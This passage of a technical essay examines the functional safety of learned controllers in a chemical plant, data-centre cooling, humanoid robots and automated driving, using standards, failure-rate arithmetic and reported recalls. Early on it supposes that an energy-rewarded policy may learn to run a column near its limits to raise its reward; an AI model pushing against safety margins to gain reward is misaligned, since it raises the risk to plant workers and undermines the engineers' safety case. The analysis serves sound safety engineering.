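If a valve sticks once in 500 years on average and is tested yearly, the probability that it is stuck when needed is 0.002 × 1/2 = 0.001. Testing it every two years would double that probability.

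The demand rate is harder to justify. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 doesn't let designers assume that an ordinary production control system causes a demand less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The assumed rate of once in ten years is therefore close to the lowest that anyone may claim for a conventional controller not built to safety standards.

### What the multiplication leaves out

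Engineers cannot assume that either number still holds for a learned controller. A policy rewarded for saving energy may learn to run the column close to a limit because doing so increases its reward. If the column then needs a shutdown once a year instead of once in ten years, the same safety system allows a dangerous event about once in 1,000 years.

Yokkaichi's record can't rule this out. If "no model-related problems" means that the policy never caused a demand on the shutdown system, four years of operation show with 95 per cent confidence only that the demand rate is below about 0.75 per year. With a shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands, a dangerous event could still occur as often as once in about 1,300 years. Supporting the original assumption of one demand in ten years would take 30 years without a demand, with the policy unchanged. To limit dangerous events to one in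 10,000 years on the present evidence, a designer would need a shutdown system that fails at most once in 7,500 demands.

The safety calculation depends on the rate of demands on the shutdown system, but the companies haven't published that rate for either the policy or the operators. The policy may well cause fewer demands than the operators did, since it isn't subject to fatigue and has reportedly held the level steady in all seasons.

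Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the shutdown is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. Suppose the policy and the safety system have separate level sensors, but both connect to the column through the same pipe. If the pipe clogs, both sensors keep showing a normal level while the column fills. If one demand in a hundred has a cause like this, which also disables the shutdown, then

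0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011 per year

or one dangerous event in about 900 years. Better valves would hardly help, because the shared pipe now accounts for most of the risk. This problem also affects conventional controllers, and the next edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such common cause failures, according to IEC. A learned policy makes them harder to anticipate, since engineers may not know which odd combination of readings will make it act dangerously.

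A shutdown can also work as designed and still be too late. Suppose the safety system acts when a vessel is 90 per cent full, and its valves take 30 seconds to close. If the level rises by 10 percentage points per minute, it stops at 95 per cent. At 25 points per minute, it would reach 102.5 per cent and the vessel would overflow. One operator told Yokogawa that a person can't operate the two control valves at the same time, but FKDPP can. Engineers who based the fastest credible rise in level on what operators could do would have to recalculate it. A limit on how fast the policy may move the control valves would help, provided the limit is outside the policy.

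Operators are also a layer of protection, and automation changes what they practise. Yokogawa says that ending round-the-clock manual control improves safety by reducing workload and errors. But a new operator who has never balanced the column by hand may respond less well when an alarm sounds and the policy has to be switched off. A plant could address this with regular practice on the simulator.

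### Google's data centres

Google uses constraint checks to limit a learned controller where the physical danger is lower. Its AI first recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, and in 2018 the company announced that it had given the system direct control. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the best action that meets a list of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks the command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

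The system also discards actions when the networks' predictions are too uncertain. If it breaks a constraint or the staff intervene, control returns to conventional rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

The local check is valuable because it still works if the cloud software sends a bad command. But it checks only the commands, not the state of the cooling system. If a pump had failed, a series of permitted cooling commands could still let a room overheat, so the data centre also needs temperature monitoring that doesn't depend on the AI. A chemical plant's safety system acts on the measured state of the plant, regardless of which command caused the problem.

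### Putting AI inside the safety function

The latest version of CENTUM also includes a soft sensor, a learned model that estimates a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. If engineers used this estimate to trigger a shutdown, the learned model would become part of the safety function, and the argument from separation would no longer hold.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers this case, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also distinguishes AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect. The Yokkaichi policy seems to belong in the first group because it can change the demand rate, even though the shutdown system is separate.

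TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements; its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements cover the same three uses and are meant to work alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed in April 2026.

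The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that series. It sorts AI algorithms into classes, following TR 5469. Engineers can develop and review a class I algorithm with the existing standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but known methods can fill the gaps. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The relevant clause in the draft published by BSI, the British standards body, applies IEC 61508 to class I directly and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't provide for class III. The pendulum law written as two neurons would presumably be class I, while a large network that watches a plant through cameras might be class III.

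The new edition will replace the one from 2010. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The general part (IEC, 2026) sets requirements on AI, human factors and security only for the hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers to outside guidance.

A learned shutdown function would also be hard to test. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from records of many similar valves, but a trained model's errors are design errors, which every copy shares. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands takes about 3,000 independent, realistic demands without a failure. A plant with one demand every ten years would take 30,000 years to produce that many, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from a simulator. A fixed threshold on a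 pressure gauge does not need this many trials, because an engineer can check the rule by reading it and technicians can test the gauge and the valve.

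## Walking robots: when switching off is not a safe fallback

A distillation column gets safer when a shutdown system closes its valves, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over. This happens with analytic controllers too, but learned policies make the problem harder to solve. The robot's usual safe state is standing upright under active control, and the controller that has to keep it standing is now often a network without a stability proof.

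### Where to put the foot

A walking robot resembles the pendulum balanced on its end, except that it can move the hinge by taking a step. In the simplest model, the body is a point mass at a constant height h and the legs weigh nothing. If x is the horizontal position of the mass and p is the point where the foot presses on the ground, then

x'' = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/h)

For a mass 0.7 metres up, ω is about 3.7 per second. To stop, the robot can step on its capture point, which Jerry Pratt and three co-authors described in 2006:

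ξ = x + x'/ω

Differentiating gives ξ' = ω(ξ − p). If the foot lands on the capture point, ξ stays there and the body coasts to rest above it. The capture point is 27 centimetres ahead of a body moving at 1 metre per second. If the foot presses anywhere else, ξ moves away from it exponentially, and the gap triples during a 0.3-second step. A robot that can step half a metre can therefore stop in one step only if the capture point is within 16 centimetres of its standing foot when the step begins. If the body is directly above that foot, the robot must be moving slower than 0.6 metres per second to stop in one step, and it needs more steps at higher speeds.

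Later designs used model-predictive control to plan several steps ahead and whole-body control to turn the plan into joint torques. Many times a second, a whole-body controller solves a problem of this form:

minimise the deviation from the planned motion, subject to the equations of motion, |F_t| ≤ μF_n at every contact, and every joint within its torque and angle limits

The solver keeps the sideways force at each contact, F_t, no greater than μF_n, where F_n is the force pressing the foot down and μ is the friction coefficient. A 35-kilogram robot standing still on one foot can push sideways with up to 206 newtons without slipping if μ is 0.6. Whenever the solver finds an answer, the modelled robot doesn't slip or exceed its joint limits, and the planned step keeps it from falling.

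On a polished floor where μ is really 0.4, the foot slips at 137 newtons even though the controller has respected every limit. The guarantee also assumes that each foot lands when and where the plan says. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that work on capture points and whole-body control did not explicitly map the states from which an emergency stop succeeds. The guarantees lost when a learned policy takes over were therefore useful but conditional, and did not include a proven emergency stop.

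### Training on randomised physics

Developers now commonly train walking policies by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated copies of the robot. The policy typically outputs a target angle for every joint 50 times a second, and a conventional feedback loop at each joint turns the targets into torques. These loops are analytic, but no solver checks the friction condition before the robot pushes off. The policy has only learned from simulated slips and falls that reduced its reward.

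Simulators are never exact, so developers vary the physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, varied friction between 0.3 and 1.0, shifted the body's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres horizontally and changed its mass by between −1 and +3 kilograms. A stability margin serves a similar purpose, but it covers every value in its range. Randomised training improves average performance over the sampled values, so the robot can still fall under some combinations.

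In 2021, the two-legged robot Cassie walked up and down real stairs without cameras, using a policy trained in simulation. The researchers had taken a training method for flat ground and added stairs of random sizes. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) cites this experiment as earlier work.

### Successes, failures and falls

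Recent policies use depth cameras and handle much harder ground. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (November 2026) reports that a Noetix E1 humanoid crossed single obstacles in 29 of 30 trials and completed four of five mixed courses. It also succeeded in 13 of 15 trials on obstacles with heights outside the training range. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams. Both policies were trained in simulation and ran on the robots without further training.

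Endurance has also improved. In January, *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reported four minutes of continuous walking over staircases and flat floors without a fall. By May, *SSR* (2026) had reported a robot walking 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset or misstep.

These demonstrations are impressive, but the samples are small. With three failures in 40 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. If falls happen at a constant rate, 40 minutes without a fall shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the robot falls fewer than 4.5 times an hour on average, or 36 times in an eight-hour shift.

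A success rate also combines falls, which can endanger people nearby, with less harmful failures. *Watch Your Step* (2026) counts falls separately, apparently in simulation. Its policy's success rate barely changed between the kinds of terrain used in training (84.6 per cent) and unseen terrain (83.1 per cent), but falls rose from 3.3 to 5.2 per cent.

### Floors that the simulator lacks

Randomisation covers only the errors that the simulator's equations can express. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested this by walking the humanoid TOCABI over a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell every time, regardless of training seed. The mat gives way underfoot, which a rigid simulated floor cannot do at any friction coefficient. The paper's method adds disturbances to the simulated joint torques,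 which can stand in for forces that the simulator leaves out. Policies trained this way crossed the mat with every seed. This is good evidence that the method works on one mat, but it gives no bound on the mismatches that the robot can tolerate.

Even a familiar error, such as misjudging friction, can have a surprising effect. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a humanoid could still stop safely. In simulation, it recognised 88.8 per cent of the unsafe states under the default physics, but only 74.7 per cent when they raised the friction. Normally the feet slide a little during hard braking, which dissipates energy. With more grip, the feet stay put and the robot tips over them.

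### Cutting the power

Industrial machines have three standard ways to stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it, while a category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, category 0 is often the easiest to trust, because it works even if the control software has crashed.

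*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that an emergency stop loses its known failure rate when the robot has to keep balancing. In a Siemens reference design for conventional machines, an emergency button signals a safety computer, which opens two heavy-duty switches in the motors' power supply. The chance that this chain fails dangerously is about seven in a billion per hour. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a similar chain around a Unitree G1 that moves small cubes beside a conveyor, with a light curtain to detect anyone who enters the open side of the cell. But their chain replaces the two switches with a wireless link and the robot's own balancing policy, for which nobody has established a failure rate.

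To test a loss of communication, the link was interrupted in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. The arrangement can therefore work, although 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. No results have yet been reported for this robot when people enter the cell while it is walking.

Stopping on two feet also takes time. A robot on one foot generally can't freeze and has to complete its step first, and stopping too abruptly can itself make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the approach speed assumed in the standard formula for placing a light curtain, covers 1.76 metres in that time, and the whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The 1.1 seconds assumes a normal wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. If the message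 takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog timer allows, the response time rises to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 metres. Neither distance includes the robot's own movement towards the person or its length if it falls.

### Deciding whether to stop or fall

A stop command may arrive when the robot can no longer stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the G1 together with two networks that judge whether it will succeed. One estimates the probability of success from simulated outcomes. The other learns a danger value V, defined by

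V(s) = max(g(s), min(l(s), V(s')))

where s' is the next state, g is positive if the robot is too low or tilted more than 46 degrees, and l is positive while it is still moving. V is negative only if the robot comes to rest before it falls. The states with negative V play the same role as a backup controller's region of attraction in run-time assurance, but the network only approximates them.

In simulation, the policy stopped safely from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 states taken from recordings of human movement. It usually worked below 2 metres per second and became much less reliable between 2 and 3. If either of two networks predicts failure in any of five consecutive readings, the robot switches its motors to damping instead of trying to stop, so that the joints resist motion while it collapses.

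In a test with 16,161 simulated stops, the policy by itself would have failed 797 times. This check wrongly approved only 31 of those stops, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. Because the robot deliberately collapses when a stop is rejected, the number of falls rises from 797 to 2,288. That might be acceptable if a damped fall does far less harm than a failed stop, but not if a person is standing next to the robot.

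The hardware results are harder to interpret. Long and colleagues triggered 30 stops during each of five motions. They list one failure in 30 for the second-hardest motion, but elsewhere give its failure rate as 50 per cent. The hardest motion failed 28 times, and the three easier ones failed in 3 to 10 per cent of attempts. They didn't record the robot's pose, so they inferred falls from the outputs of the networks they were testing.

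Sun and colleagues use their own predictor to trigger a stop while the robot can still stop. On a real G1, the predictor recognised 94.1 per cent of unsafe states but also classed 30 per cent of safe states as unsafe. They argue that a stricter threshold, which caught more than 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation, satisfies SIL 2, which allows at most one failure in 100 demands. This isn't convincing, because the predictor missed about one unsafe state in 17 on the real robot, the simulated figure doesn't include failures of the stop itself, and SIL 2 also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process. Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which concluded five months later that such a monitor can reduce risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

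### A crouch or a second controller

A robot that crouches before it loses power falls a shorter distance. Lowering the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram robot from 0.7 to 0.35 metres halves the energy released in a fall, from 240 to 120 joules. If the robot can sit or kneel in a position that needs no balancing, switching off becomes safe again. But it needs working balance control on the way down, and a robot crouching on two feet may still topple. All the stopping experiments described above used a standing posture as the target, so they provide no direct evidence about crouching.

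A separate balance controller, as in the Simplex design, would need its own computer and, ideally, its own sensors. The stopping policy of Long and colleagues lacks this independence because it works by sending speed targets to a walking network, so it would be useless if that network failed.

The American company Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier version of its humanoid Digit relied on an external safety controller and fell if communication failed. The company then added a category 1 stop and an onboard safety computer that can step in when the main control system makes a mistake. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the computer provides safety functions at performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rating doesn't measure how often Digit keeps its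 balance during a stop, and Agility doesn't explain in its account what balances the robot if the main control system has failed.

### Controlling the fall

If a fall is unavoidable, a policy can still influence how the robot lands. Meng and colleagues built a system with one network that predicts falls and another that takes over when a fall is coming. In simulation, the predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06 per cent of stable states. Because the predictor runs 50 times a second, that error rate would produce a false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. The errors may well cluster in a few difficult moments instead, and the predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed a real robot.

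In simulation, the falling policy cut the average peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with letting the walking policy continue. On the real robot, it cut peak impulse by 22 per cent compared with damping. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover stairs, where falls can do the most damage.

All of this protects the robot. The training penalises contact with the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as contact with the torso, because those parts are fragile and expensive. The policy receives no information about people, so it can't steer away from them. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to reduce damage to the robot. The 0.41-second warning doesn't help a bystander much either, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers only 66 centimetres in that time,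 even if they react instantly.

Padding works without power or a correct prediction. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested soft protectors in real falls, including one after the power failed during a dance, and the robot still worked afterwards. Padding should also soften a blow to a person, but the robot's survival is only indirect evidence of that.

Public data do not yet show how often humanoids hurt people. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) classified 126 hazardous events and labelled 18 of them (14 per cent) as falls onto a human. These events show which kinds of accident to plan for, but the 14 per cent is not an injury rate because they came from research papers, company demonstration reports and online videos rather than an accident register.

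### Keeping people away

Physical barriers are currently the most dependable protection. A barrier that is strong enough and far enough from the robot protects people whatever the policy does. Agility Robotics says that every Digit robot deployed in the field works behind one. Its *Beyond the Hype* also reports that Digit passed a safety inspection by a recognised test laboratory at a customer's warehouse. This is useful evidence about that installation, but it doesn't show that people could safely work beside the robot without barriers.

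Barriers also defeat much of the purpose of a humanoid, which is to work in spaces designed for people. Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to share a space with workers by keeping a safe distance from them. That distance would have to allow for the robot's stopping time and for its height, in case it falls over.

### Standards written for stable machines

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards, provide protective stops, limit the robot's motion and safeguard the people around it. According to the engineering association IEEE (2025), the standard typically requires the most important safety functions to reach performance level d and restricts which hardware designs manufacturers may use.

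IEEE finds that standards like this one are implicitly written for robots with a fixed or statically stable base. Locking every joint and cutting the power is a conventional safe state for an arm, but a humanoid may topple in that state. Safety standards also commonly require that stopping create no new hazards, yet a humanoid may have to step or swing its arms to stop.

The numerical targets are also a poor fit, because a failure rate per hour suits a component that wears out at random, such as a switch. A walking robot can fall even when every component works as designed, since whether it recovers its balance depends on its posture, the floor and the push it has just received. IEEE therefore recommends testing how often the whole behaviour succeeds, alongside the usual analysis of component failures, but no standard methods for such tests exist yet.

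Neighbouring standards don't fill the gap. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, which is an early stage. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN began a project in March to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

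ISO 25785-1 applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it won't cover homes or shops. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular tasks. China is preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes safety and aims for completion by 2028.

### Self-evolving safety functions

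European law will change sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says the old directive stops applying the same day, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between them.

The regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of machinery. A European Parliament summary lists two that concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

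The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also those whose weights changed only during training. Most deployed models, including typical walking policies, have fixed weights. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* takes the broad view that the wording covers AI-based safety systems. Under the narrow view, a manufacturer could avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing the network, even though freezing it does not prove it safe.

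The learned part must also ensure a safety function. A robot arm's learned grasping policy need not do so if a separate circuit can cut the power. If a humanoid has to balance to stop safely, its walking policy is hard to keep out of the safety function. An independent analytic balance controller would give the manufacturer a stronger case for treating the learned policy as an ordinary part of the machine.

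## Automated driving: from written rules to end-to-end networks

A car can stop without falling over, so it has a better fallback than a humanoid robot. But no barrier keeps the public away from it, and stopping in the wrong place can cause a crash. Driving as a whole never had an analytic controller. Formulas can steer a car along a chosen path, but people chose that path, and later software chose it by following written rules. End-to-end networks replace those rules.

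### Two ways to choose a path

In a modular driving system, one module locates the car on a map, another turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, and a third predicts how those objects will move. A planner then uses this information to choose a path. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, point out that engineers can debug and replace each module separately.

If a planner contains the rule "if a school bus has its stop arm out, stop and wait", a reviewer can find that line, add an imaginary bus to the list of objects and check that the planned path ends before it. The car is guaranteed to stop only if the bus is on the list, and that has always depended on a recognition module, which is usually a neural network.

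Nobody can write a rule for every driving situation. An end-to-end network instead learns to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training: the network first imitates good human drivers, which works well in common situations but poorly in rare ones, and reinforcement learning then concentrates on the rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. A reviewer of such a network can't find a line of code that handles school buses, and there may be no list of objects to add them to.

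Other companies combine the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that also outputs objects and road layout, which other software can check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the head of onboard software at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (robotaxis), says that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. The British company Wayve uses one large network to turn sensor data into motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone won't remove such errors, so the architecture must also support a safety case. According to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, Wayve planned robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and consumer cars from 2027.

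Tesla argues that the regulations should change. Its *Article 39*, a filing for European approval of its driver-supervised system, calls the network incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and requests five exemptions. One would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic, since a car that drives much slower than everyone else can be a hazard. But Tesla would be choosing to give up one of the easiest guarantees to keep with a learned policy, because a single comparison outside the network can enforce a speed limit.

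### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to keep some rules provable however the car chooses its path. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, because nothing can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, may have nowhere to go if a neighbour swerves. RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

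For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less.

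Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. When a situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for this response to prevent a collision. The response ends in a safe situation, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous one. In traffic, RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of these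 rules, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 90 metres, and with only 79 it could hit the front car at 9.5 m/s. Setting B, the front car's assumed maximum braking, to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to stay 135 metres back and assume every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. Assuming the rear car can always brake at 8 m/s² would cut the distance to 19 metres, but that assumption might fail on a wet road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

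### The proof starts after perception

The formula assumes the gap and both speeds are correct, but a real car estimates them using sensors and learned perception. A slightly larger margin can cover small errors. For example, if the front car is doing 29 m/s and the sensors report 30, the calculated distance is less than 4 metres too short. But if the network doesn't detect a stationary lorry, the software never calculates a distance to it, and the car hits the lorry even though the proof is correct.

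Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving. If two subsystems each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. About 95,000 hours of recorded driving without such an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a subsystem meets the 32,000-hour figure. This is close to the 100,000 hours of data they say their method needs.

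The saving is enormous, but it depends on the subsystems making different mistakes, as it did with the airport sign reader's two networks. Camera and radar subsystems fail for more varied reasons than two camera networks do, but if both learned from recordings of the same fleet, both may lack examples of the same rare vehicle.

### A simpler system that vets the path

A checker design applies the Simplex architecture to driving. A network proposes a path, and a simpler system checks it against nearby objects and physical limits before the car follows it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can serve as the checker because it doesn't depend on how the network produced the path.

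The fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, the industry term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. A fallback that only brakes is easy to verify, but it may leave the car in a live motorway lane. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer but can require changing lanes, which needs working perception and a planner. The fallback then becomes a second driving system with many of the same verification problems.

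In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software. This is close to the textbook design, but the CLA's system is driver assistance, so it also relies on a human supervisor. NVIDIA's announcement gives no figures for how often the classical stack intervenes or misses a dangerous path.

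*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes Waymo's checker as a separate, AI-based system that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. It may catch mistakes that a distance formula would miss. But a checker restores a proof only if engineers can verify it, and verifying a learned checker requires much the same kind of evidence as verifying the network it checks.

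### Paths that hit nothing

Several of Waymo's recent failures involved paths that would have satisfied a distance formula. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles after robotaxis passed stopped school buses, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 because cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

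A checker that measures only distances would accept a path through a closed lane if the lane were empty. To reject the path, it must interpret a row of cones as "closed" or a raised hand as "wait". Three months before the November recall, Waymo had cited police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car interpret.

According to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem when it filed the recall, so its cars are staying off freeways. This restriction narrows the operational design domain. It is a crude remedy, but route-planning software can enforce it whatever path the network would have chosen.

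*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies a checker for this kind of error. The checker predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe, keep out of restricted areas and still have enough fuel to complete its route. Tsai and Hariri tested it in a simple highway simulator by giving the car faulty commands, with 108 runs per method.

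A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the route errors, and 44 per cent of runs succeeded, the same as with no monitor. With the new checker, 73 per cent succeeded, and entries into restricted areas fell from 31 to 15 per cent. When the checker looked ahead only one or two steps, 52 to 54 per cent succeeded. In a smaller test where a learned policy issued the commands, the checker raised the success rate from 28 to 75 per cent.

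In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback had taken over but the mission still failed. The fallback only slows down and follows the lane, which often isn't enough in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback is now the main weakness rather than detection, although detection was late or absent in nine of those failures. Detection was also easier than it would be on a road, because the simulator supplies the restricted areas to the checker, while Waymo's cars would have to recognise a new closure from the cones.

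### Counting miles

Without a proof for the whole system, developers rely on statistics. Suppose each mile carries an independent probability p of a fatal crash. The chance of driving N miles without one is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

At a rate of p deaths per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a death falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. This gives the same 3/N upper bound on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, as for tests of aircraft software. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this bound to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars match that rate takes 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death.

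That requirement assumes no fatal crashes. A single one would raise it to about 435 million miles, and showing that the car is twice as safe as human drivers would take 550 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, which would be too few even if none had involved a death.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a lower figure of 30 million miles for showing that a car is as safe as a human driver, because they assume a death rate about three times as high and require less confidence in the result. They calculate that showing a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers would take 30 billion miles of testing. They add that a company can easily collect miles on empty roads, but those miles barely test how the car copes with other drivers.

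### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the same software drives every mile. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning code means collecting the miles again, since nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. That requirement is too strict for some changes. If engineers can show that new code runs only in car parks, the old motorway miles still count. But retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, so no part of the old record may clearly still apply.

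A new fault could also stay hidden for a long time. If it caused one death per 100 million miles, it would nearly double the human rate. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take 25 weeks, on average, to have the first such death, and by then the company may have changed the software again.

Simulation helps, but it has a similar problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crash rate can still be wrong about the next. For example, the new policy might occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers. The old policy never made it, so nobody had checked how the simulated drivers react to it. Waymo tests updates in simulation, and its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for safety-relevant changes. This is better than counting miles alone, but the crash rate of new software remains a prediction until that software has driven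 on real roads.

The school-bus recall shows that even a targeted update can have disappointing results. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the installation was finished. That count does not establish that the fix failed, and it is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven before and after. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

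### What the crash records show

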